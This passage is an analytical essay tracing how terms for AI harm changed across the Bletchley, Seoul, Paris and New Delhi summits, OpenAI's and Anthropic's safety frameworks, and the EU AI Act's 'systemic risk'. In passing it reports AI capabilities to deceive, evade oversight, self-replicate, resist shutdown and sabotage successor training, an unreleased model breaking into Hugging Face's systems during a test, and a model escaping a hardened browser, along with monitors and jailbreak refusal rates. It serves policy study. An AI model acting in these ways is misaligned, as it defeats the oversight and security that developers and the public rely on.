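Some people in Britain wanted less talk of existential risk. Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, a professional body for computing professionals, told ITPro he was pleased that the declaration addressed disinformation, which he considered "more pressing than speculation about existential risk".

Chinese and Western academics, by contrast, called in a statement for stricter measures to address AI's "existential risk to humanity" than those in the Bletchley text or the executive order that President Biden had signed that week. Meyer, who took this from a *Financial Times* report, wrote that several of the Chinese signatories were attending the summit. He cautioned that their view was not the official Chinese line, though it might indicate where that line was going. As in the extinction statement, people signing as individuals could use a word that their governments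 had avoided.

### What followed from Bletchley

The declaration ended with a promise to meet again in 2024. Britain had wanted a summit every six months. South Korea co-hosted the second in May 2024, roughly on schedule, but France held the third nine months after that and India the fourth a year later.

Before Bletchley, Britain proposed an annual "state of the science" report by experts whom the participating countries would nominate. The report would summarize existing research without producing new research. An interim version of the resulting International AI Safety Report came out shortly before the Seoul summit.

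On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group discussed testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not among them. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. That week Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute, days after Sunak announced a British one.

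Little of this can be credited to the wording. Britain had planned the scientific report and the later summits before the negotiators settled the text, and the two institutes needed no agreement with China. The declaration gave these projects public support from 28 countries, which may have helped them survive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, told ITPro that the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. He hoped the next summit would produce agreement on international standards and monitoring.

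The later summits produced new texts with different signatories. The table gives the strongest wording about harm in each text and shows whether three leading AI powers signed it.

| Text | Strongest wording | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "severe risks" | yes | no | yes |
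| Paris statement, February 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | no | yes | no |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | yes | yes | yes |

### Seoul replaces the harm with a capability

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains the three documents that came out of the Seoul summit. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted two of them, a declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. The same parties had joined the testing discussion at Bletchley. In these two documents they wrote of a "broad range of risks" and used no term for extreme harm.

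Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. "Catastrophic" does not appear in it, but "severe" appears eight times, always describing a risk or its level, whereas the adjectives in the Bletchley text described harm. A "severe risk" need not involve an enormous disaster, since a smaller but very likely harm could also qualify.

"Severe" probably describes a smaller risk than "catastrophic", but the ministers were more specific about what they meant by it than the Bletchley governments had been about "catastrophic". They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or replicating without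 permission. Some of what the negotiators had cut from the Bletchley draft thus returned six months later in more technical language.

They also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". In practice, a government or company would first test whether a model has one of the dangerous capabilities, then assess how bad the risk would be without safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens. A model could therefore reach the threshold and still be acceptable to release if its safeguards worked.

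Such a threshold is based on what a model can do and doesn't specify how many people would have to die. A model that gave a small group real help in making a nerve agent would fit the ministers' description of a severe risk whether the group could kill ten people or ten thousand. The test can therefore be used before a disaster, when there are no deaths to count. But any judgement about size then depends on words such as "meaningfully", which countries could interpret differently.

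Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, divided the work between companies, which would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and governments, which would work together on where "risks become severe". Sixteen companies had promised to do their part the day before, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government headlined the ministers' part *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the ministers' text contains only a "plan to collaborate" and "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

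China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul statement on "severe" risks. MLex (2024) reported that China was present at the ministerial meetings but was "not part of the agreements", and the British government spoke only of continued engagement. The weaker adjective is unlikely to have been the reason China did not sign. The Seoul statement went further than the Bletchley text by involving external evaluations, joint testing guidelines and shared thresholds, any of which could have mattered more to Beijing. Brazil and Ireland had also joined at Bletchley but did not join at Seoul, where Mexico and New Zealand were new.

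### Paris drops the thresholds

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety". The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest, and does not use the words "catastrophic" or "severe". This text went to EU governments three days before the meeting, for adoption there.

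The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The only danger it names is the risk to "information integrity", which roughly means false or manipulated information. The Bletchley Declaration had listed this as a danger that AI might amplify, after cybersecurity and biotechnology, which the Paris statement leaves out.

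The Seoul ministers had wanted proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit. The Paris text mentions neither the proposals nor the thresholds, which were the governments' half of the Seoul plan, and does not explain the omission. It does refer to voluntary commitments, which were the companies' half.

According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), 58 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on 11 February, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A later count, in Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), gives 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The American delegation, now representing Donald Trump's administration, warned that regulation could slow innovation. The statement contained no magnitude term to object to, but its participants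 did commit to a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both under the United Nations, and a government hostile to international regulation could object to those.

### New Delhi drops the risk

India held the fourth summit in February 2026. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The resulting *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) goes further than the Paris statement by omitting the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" entirely.

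One clause of the 2026 declaration resembles the Bletchley text closely enough to compare the two directly. In 2023 the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "aspects" does not indicate size or even imply harm. The 2026 sentence also recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

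News reports made the declaration sound more specific than it is. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, described the declaration's tone as cautious on risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to "devastating new pathogens". None of these dangers appears in the text.

The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted India's focus on development with the emphasis on frontier risks at the three earlier summits. The contrast holds for Bletchley and Seoul, but the Paris text already focused on development and no longer mentioned those risks. Many of the countries that joined in New Delhi had not taken part at Bletchley in 2023. For a government whose citizens have little access to computing power, affordability may matter more than the dangers of models that other countries build.

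India's government delayed the release by a day to gain more signatures. The embassy's list has 89 countries and organizations, among them the United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The last-minute effort did not weaken the passage on security. A revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already had that paragraph word for word on 10 February, eight days before the summit opened, so if anyone removed stronger language, they did so before then.

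Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told AFP that its wide support, especially from the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, showed an "AI-industry approved" agenda. The American position fits her reading reasonably well. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (eNCA, 2026). At the same summit, the United States and India signed a separate declaration in which they promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

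The Paris text had also dropped the strong words, but that was not enough to win American support. The United States more likely supported the New Delhi declaration because it never mentions governance and includes no plan for a UN dialogue or panel. The Biden administration had accepted both "catastrophic" and "severe" in texts that created no binding duties. Trump's officials seem to have cared more about the prospect of international rules than about the words used to describe risk.

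## Severe and extreme harm in companies' safety frameworks

The Seoul ministers described severe risks by what a model could do, without giving a minimum number of deaths. Researchers had developed that approach a year earlier, using the word "extreme".

In the same month as the extinction statement, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test their models for the ability to cause disasters. They called a risk extreme if the harm would be very large even relative to how widely people used the model. Their examples were tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states.

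The pandemic that Bostrom and Ćirković used to illustrate a global catastrophe would kill at least a hundred times as many people as the threshold for an extreme risk. A disaster confined to a single city could therefore count as extreme while falling well short of a global catastrophe.

### From a death toll to a test

A developer can ask which abilities a model would need to cause a disaster of a given size and then test for them, although no laboratory test can measure how many people the model will kill. For an engineered disease, one such ability is giving workable instructions for assembling a biological weapon, and experts can check whether a model's instructions would work.

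Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons, and escaping the developer's systems to run copies elsewhere. They also wanted separate tests of a model's propensity to do harm, such as whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals nobody gave it. In a 2022 survey they cited, 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Very few existing tests covered risks on that scale.

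"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Because the rule assumes this, developers don't have to estimate how likely misuse is, which is hard to do before release. The assumption also makes the rule cautious, since a model can count as highly dangerous even if nobody ever tries to misuse it.

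Shevlane and colleagues counted "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" as a possible extreme harm, but they left structural risks out of their proposal. These risks depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, so testing the model alone reveals less about them. A slow decline in public debate could easily be a structural risk, in which case it would be large enough to count as extreme but too dependent on the rest of society for a developer to test.

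Worrying results could justify delaying or pausing a training run, or training a smaller model instead. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that an outside auditor or a regulator might eventually have to approve risky runs.

### The promise at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers signed their statement, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, xAI and Samsung Electronics. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai also agreed, although China's government did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations had joined by February 2025.

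Each company promised to publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". If the company found that safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government.

Whether a risk is intolerable depends on how likely the harm is as well as how severe it would be. Two companies could agree that 5,000 deaths would be severe and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of them is tolerable. The commitments don't specify which harms are severe or what chance of them is tolerable. Freshfields, a law firm, noted that each company's framework would set out the risks "deemed by it" to be intolerable, and Tech Monitor reported that the parties had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds.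 The companies were to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". A company could still set its thresholds so high that it kept the promise without ever having to stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, and both have since rewritten them. OpenAI's revision introduced a new term for the size of a risk, and Anthropic's changed what the company promises.

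### OpenAI moves from "catastrophic" to "severe"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, addressed "catastrophic risk", which it defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The definition included existential risk.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "severe harm" instead, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold stayed the same, but "many individuals" became "thousands". Thousands is lower than the tens of thousands of deaths in the 2023 research proposal, so "severe" is a broader term than "extreme" in this respect.

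The 2025 definition no longer mentions existential risk. It still covers extinction, which would kill far more than a few thousand people, but not a permanent tyranny that killed few people and left the economy intact. The 2023 wording could have covered such a tyranny as an existential risk.

OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision: stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases called for tests that could keep up, the field was changing quickly, and OpenAI had gained experience. None of these explains the change of word. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", and a footnote to the definition explains its "high bar" by saying that the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. This explains why the threshold is high but not the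 choice of word. "Severe" may simply have been the current term, since OpenAI had promised at Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks.

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy, as well as severe. The company said that Meta's framework had informed these criteria. Three categories meet them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

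Nuclear weapons can cause severe harm, but in 2025 OpenAI moved them to a list of subjects for further research. It said that much of the information it would need to study the danger fully is classified.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle them through its usage rules and its investigations of influence operations.

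In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". He also recalled the 2023 threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could presumably talk an official into opening a weapons laboratory or a bank into emptying its accounts, which would meet any of the definitions above. OpenAI's reasoning fits ordinary political propaganda much better than it fits the extreme case in its earlier threshold.

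### High, Critical and "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI sets two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone who has basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Critical capability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, such as enabling an expert to design a novel pathogen comparable to the most dangerous known ones. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it plans no release. It must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

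Neither level corresponds to a larger number of deaths than the other. OpenAI writes that a novel pathogen could cause millions of deaths, but it defines the Critical level for self-improving AI by speed. One way to reach that level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Severe harm would come later, if the company could no longer recognize or control new risks in time.

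A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear "what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The complaint seems fair, because the decision depends at least as much on the word "sufficiently", which has no number attached, as on "thousands of people", which is a fairly clear threshold.

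OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law. It uses "systemic risk" to cover both California's catastrophic risk and the EU's systemic risk. The company describes systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm", including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe harm in this framework but not in OpenAI's other one. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

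The two frameworks' tests hardly differ, though. For both cyberattacks and biological weapons, the top tier in the legal framework repeats the voluntary framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI asks the same question about what the model can do whether the threshold is 50 deaths or several thousand, so there is little reason to think that either number determines how carefully it tests.

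The legal framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of its four categories of risk. The voluntary framework had dropped this subject, and the legal one presumably restores it because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires it. OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory" and still believes that monitoring after release may be the best response.

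### Anthropic keeps the word and changes the promise

Anthropic still uses the term "catastrophic risk". Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, uses it generally to mean "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning, and it covers statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

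This definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount. The policy comes closest to doing so in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which refers to damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19", a disease that killed millions. For weapons of known types, the policy requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so the reader must already know what "catastrophic" means.

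Another threshold, for sabotage, does not require a catastrophe to follow directly. It concerns AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could, for instance, tamper with the training of their successors. Anthropic asks whether such sabotage could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of "a later global catastrophe". A model could cross the threshold as soon as its tampering became plausible, although any deaths might be years away. A definition based on the damage from a single incident would have trouble covering such a case.

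Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) mainly changed what the company commits to do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic describes its earlier commitment as reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did.

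Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On novel biological weapons, for example, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models do not significantly help attackers cause catastrophic harm, even attackers with ample money and staff. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share with policymakers ideas for detecting such weapons. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, although it has made some commitments that apply if competitors do the same.

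Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is strongest when a close rival would not follow the pause. It is weaker when the company leads by a wide margin or its own model is the main source of risk, because a pause would then lower the risk whatever others did. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

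In place of the old promise, the company must now publish a safety roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments". The reports explain, among other things, why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, so a high risk could in principle be acceptable if the benefits were large enough. After readers asked for clarifications, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, but this does not require it to pause.

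The table compares the current terms and their consequences.

| Framework | Term | Size of harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voluntary | severe harm | thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High: no deployment without sufficient safeguards. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| OpenAI, legal | systemic risk | includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident | no deployment unless OpenAI brings the risk to an acceptable level |
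| Anthropic, version 3.0 | catastrophic risk | no number | Anthropic's own plan of safeguards, with regular Risk Reports; some stricter steps depend on competitors |

### Astra reaches the Critical level

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update its framework before it had one. The first such model came sixteen months later.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but the incident had already led OpenAI to restrict its research systems.

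Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring also came to require more computing power, adding an estimated 20% to what the monitored activity needed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

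OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model qualifies as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence came from automated tests and from experts. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the experts' assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took over the computer running it, and it separately gained full control of a hardened operating system.

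OpenAI had decided in advance that a model with these abilities posed a risk of severe harm. It therefore did not have to show that Astra would cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and none of this evidence is an estimate of casualties. The 2023 research proposal was meant to work this way, and the approach allowed the company to act before anyone was hurt.

The label limited access to some of Astra's capabilities more than access to the model as a whole. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" and planned to make Astra available soon. Advanced cybersecurity work was open only to a small group of testers at first, and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue program. Other users would get a version trained to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, that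 version refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Monitors would also interrupt the model if it appeared to be acting without authorization.

Whether OpenAI followed its instruction to halt development is debatable. Its posts describe pauses in particular kinds of work, followed by smaller-scale training under stricter controls, but no complete halt. In the company's favor, the instruction applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it believed it had done so by the time it formally applied the label. It had restarted its largest run four days before that, on 28 August.

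On a stricter reading, the halt should have begun on 7 August. According to OpenAI's legal framework, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as a precaution. If it had applied that practice to the halt, it would have stopped all development of Astra until the new safeguards were ready. OpenAI also had not published the update it had expected to make before reaching the Critical level. On 18 August it still described the revision as future work, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 conditions, in nearly the same words.

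The "Critical" label delayed work and cost money, which the word "catastrophic" never did at Bletchley. But OpenAI itself decided what "Critical" meant, whether Astra qualified, which safeguards were sufficient and when work could resume.

### Companies as authors of their own limits

Critics of voluntary frameworks object that a company can change a definition when it becomes inconvenient, and the frameworks contain some evidence for this. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic stopped promising to meet its safety standards regardless of what competitors do. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and find that the change did not meaningfully increase the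 overall risk. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of these conditions.

The people who apply a definition can change too. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Revisions can improve a framework. "Thousands of people" is easier to check than "many individuals", and without revisions a company would have to keep the thresholds it guessed at in 2023. Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. But when a company gives no reason for a change, as with OpenAI's new magnitude term, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change corrects the framework or weakens it.

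Defenders reply that the frameworks gave legislators a starting point. GovAI's analysis describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's legal framework relies on capability thresholds and safeguards, as its voluntary testing does, so the company can reuse much of that testing to meet legal duties to publish a framework.

This reply is convincing about the procedure but less so about the definitions. California's law uses the term "catastrophic risk", as the companies did in 2023, but its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition. The plain meaning that Anthropic relied on would have been too vague to enforce. Legislators could adopt the companies' practice of testing and reporting while choosing their own numbers. That made the companies' early work useful to legislators, but it doesn't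 justify letting the companies set the definitions.

Both companies now say they want common rules. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in training that September.

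OpenAI's proposed thresholds use no magnitude term. They would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. Perplexity is a number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that its values are hard to compare between laboratories. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, added that OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, so nobody outside the company could verify them.

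## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own definitions and can change them, but the European Union's AI Act binds both companies. It uses the term "systemic risk" for the most serious risks of general-purpose AI. European lawmakers had already used the term for banks and social media platforms, with rather different meanings. The AI Act sets no threshold for it in deaths or financial losses. A company takes on extra duties when its model is about as capable as the best in the world, which is usually judged by how much computation went into training it.

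### From banks to platforms

In finance, a risk is systemic if it threatens the whole system rather than just one part of it. Suppose a bank cannot repay five others, two of those fail, and worried depositors then empty their accounts at other banks. People who never dealt with the first bank lose money. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes Kaufman and Scott's definition, in which the evidence for systemic risk is that most or all parts of the system move together. An EU definition for the financial sector refers to potentially "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy".

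In 2003 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, applied the term "systemic risk" to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. It argued that technological connections give accidents, diseases and attacks more ways to spread. Carey's example is air travel, which brings help to disasters faster but also carried COVID-19 around the world. As in banking, the risk is contagion, though of something other than debt.

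The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, moved further from the financial meaning. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. As Carey notes, the law never defines the term, but it lists the risks as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, children and personal well-being. These risks are systemic mainly because a large part of the population uses the service. None of them requires one failure to cause another.

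A recent case shows how small the individual harms can be. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission found millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of impressions. Some victims may lose a lot of money, but this is far from a catastrophe in any sense used in the academic literature.

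### The negotiations of late 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use. A program that screens job applicants is "high-risk" because of its use in hiring. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme, since the model behind it has no single purpose.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to agree on the law but responded differently. The Parliament's text of June 2023 used the name "foundation models" for large models that companies can adapt to many tasks, and set requirements that applied before anyone built these models into a product. The Council preferred to regulate "general purpose AI systems" that people might use for a high-risk purpose. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter report in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that several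 governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's position that autumn. The negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note its presidency wrote ten days earlier, shows how "systemic risk" made the deal possible. It proposed replacing "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and creating two tiers. Every provider would have "only very limited obligations". Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to look for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. This gave the Parliament rules for models themselves and gave the governments that feared for their own AI companies a lighter regime for most of those companies.

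The new tier helped with two further disputes. The presidency asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk. It also proposed that a new AI Office inside the Commission supervise general-purpose models, while national authorities kept supervising most other AI.

The definition changed between this note and the final law:

| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
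|---|---|---|
| Effect required | "serious negative impact" | "significant impact" |
| On what | "products, capital and services and the society as a whole" | "the Union market" |
| Interests named | national security, public policy, public health | public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| Spread | not mentioned | "propagated at scale across the value chain" |
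| Computation that creates a presumption | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | enough to put a model in the upper tier | one criterion among several |

"Significant" is weaker than "serious", and it need not refer to something bad. The tenfold cut in the computing threshold also widened the category. Fundamental rights had been a priority of the Parliament, which probably influenced their inclusion. National security may have disappeared because the EU treaties leave it to the member states.

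The draft would have required every provider to evaluate its model by standardized methods. The final Act requires this only of providers of upper-tier models.

### Reading Article 3(65)

The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online edition of the Act's definitions, is a single sentence with several conditions.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, whereas "catastrophic" describes only severity. The Act sets no minimum for either, so both a very probable, medium-sized harm and an improbable disaster could count.

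Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition does not require any connection with harm, so a model could qualify by proving theorems or writing software as well as its best competitors.

"Specific to" seems to exclude dangers that weaker models pose equally. Spam is a poor candidate for systemic risk because an old model can already write it, whereas designing a new pathogen may need a frontier model. Discrimination is harder to classify because weak models discriminate too, perhaps more than strong ones, but more employers may rely on a strong model.

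The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on the interests in the table. Grammatically, both cases require an impact on the market. This is an odd way to describe the harm from an engineered epidemic, even though a large one would disrupt trade. The wording probably reflects the Act's legal basis, which Gstrein and colleagues point out is mainly the EU's power to harmonize the rules of its internal market.

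The clause about reach looks like a remnant of the November draft, in which having many business users was enough on its own. The Act defines risk by harm, so popularity alone should not satisfy the definition, although a model that half of Europe's companies use has a significant market impact even if it works perfectly. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy* presents a paper by the legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds two possible interpretations of the sentence, each raising different problems about where the risk comes from and how far it affects the market. He also objects to the near-repetition of "high-impact" and "significant impact".

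"Reasonably foreseeable" allows the authorities to act before anyone is hurt. The phrase closely follows "actual or foreseeable negative effects" in the Digital Services Act. The drafters had that law in mind, since the November note includes recitals that would have let very large platforms meet the AI Act's risk duties partly through their existing assessments.

The last condition is that the effects "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to the people who use those products. If a model rates women's job applications slightly lower than men's and 5,000 recruitment programs use it, the same fault operates in thousands of companies at once, although no company's mistake caused another's. This resembles a batch of defective brakes more than a banking crisis. Carey makes a related distinction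 between financial systemic risk, which comes from inside the linked institutions, and the risk from AI, much of which comes from how models interact with the society around them.

### Recital 110 and its two lists

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks but creates no duty because it is part of the preamble. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the passage.

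In one sentence, the recital lists major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It does not rank these or set a minimum size for any of them.

The recital then gives a second list, of dangers that "international approaches have so far identified". It includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed on in November 2023, contains exactly the same phrase, which had replaced the British draft's warning about AI systems seeking influence. The phrase thus entered European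 law, though only in a recital and without the declaration's word "catastrophic".

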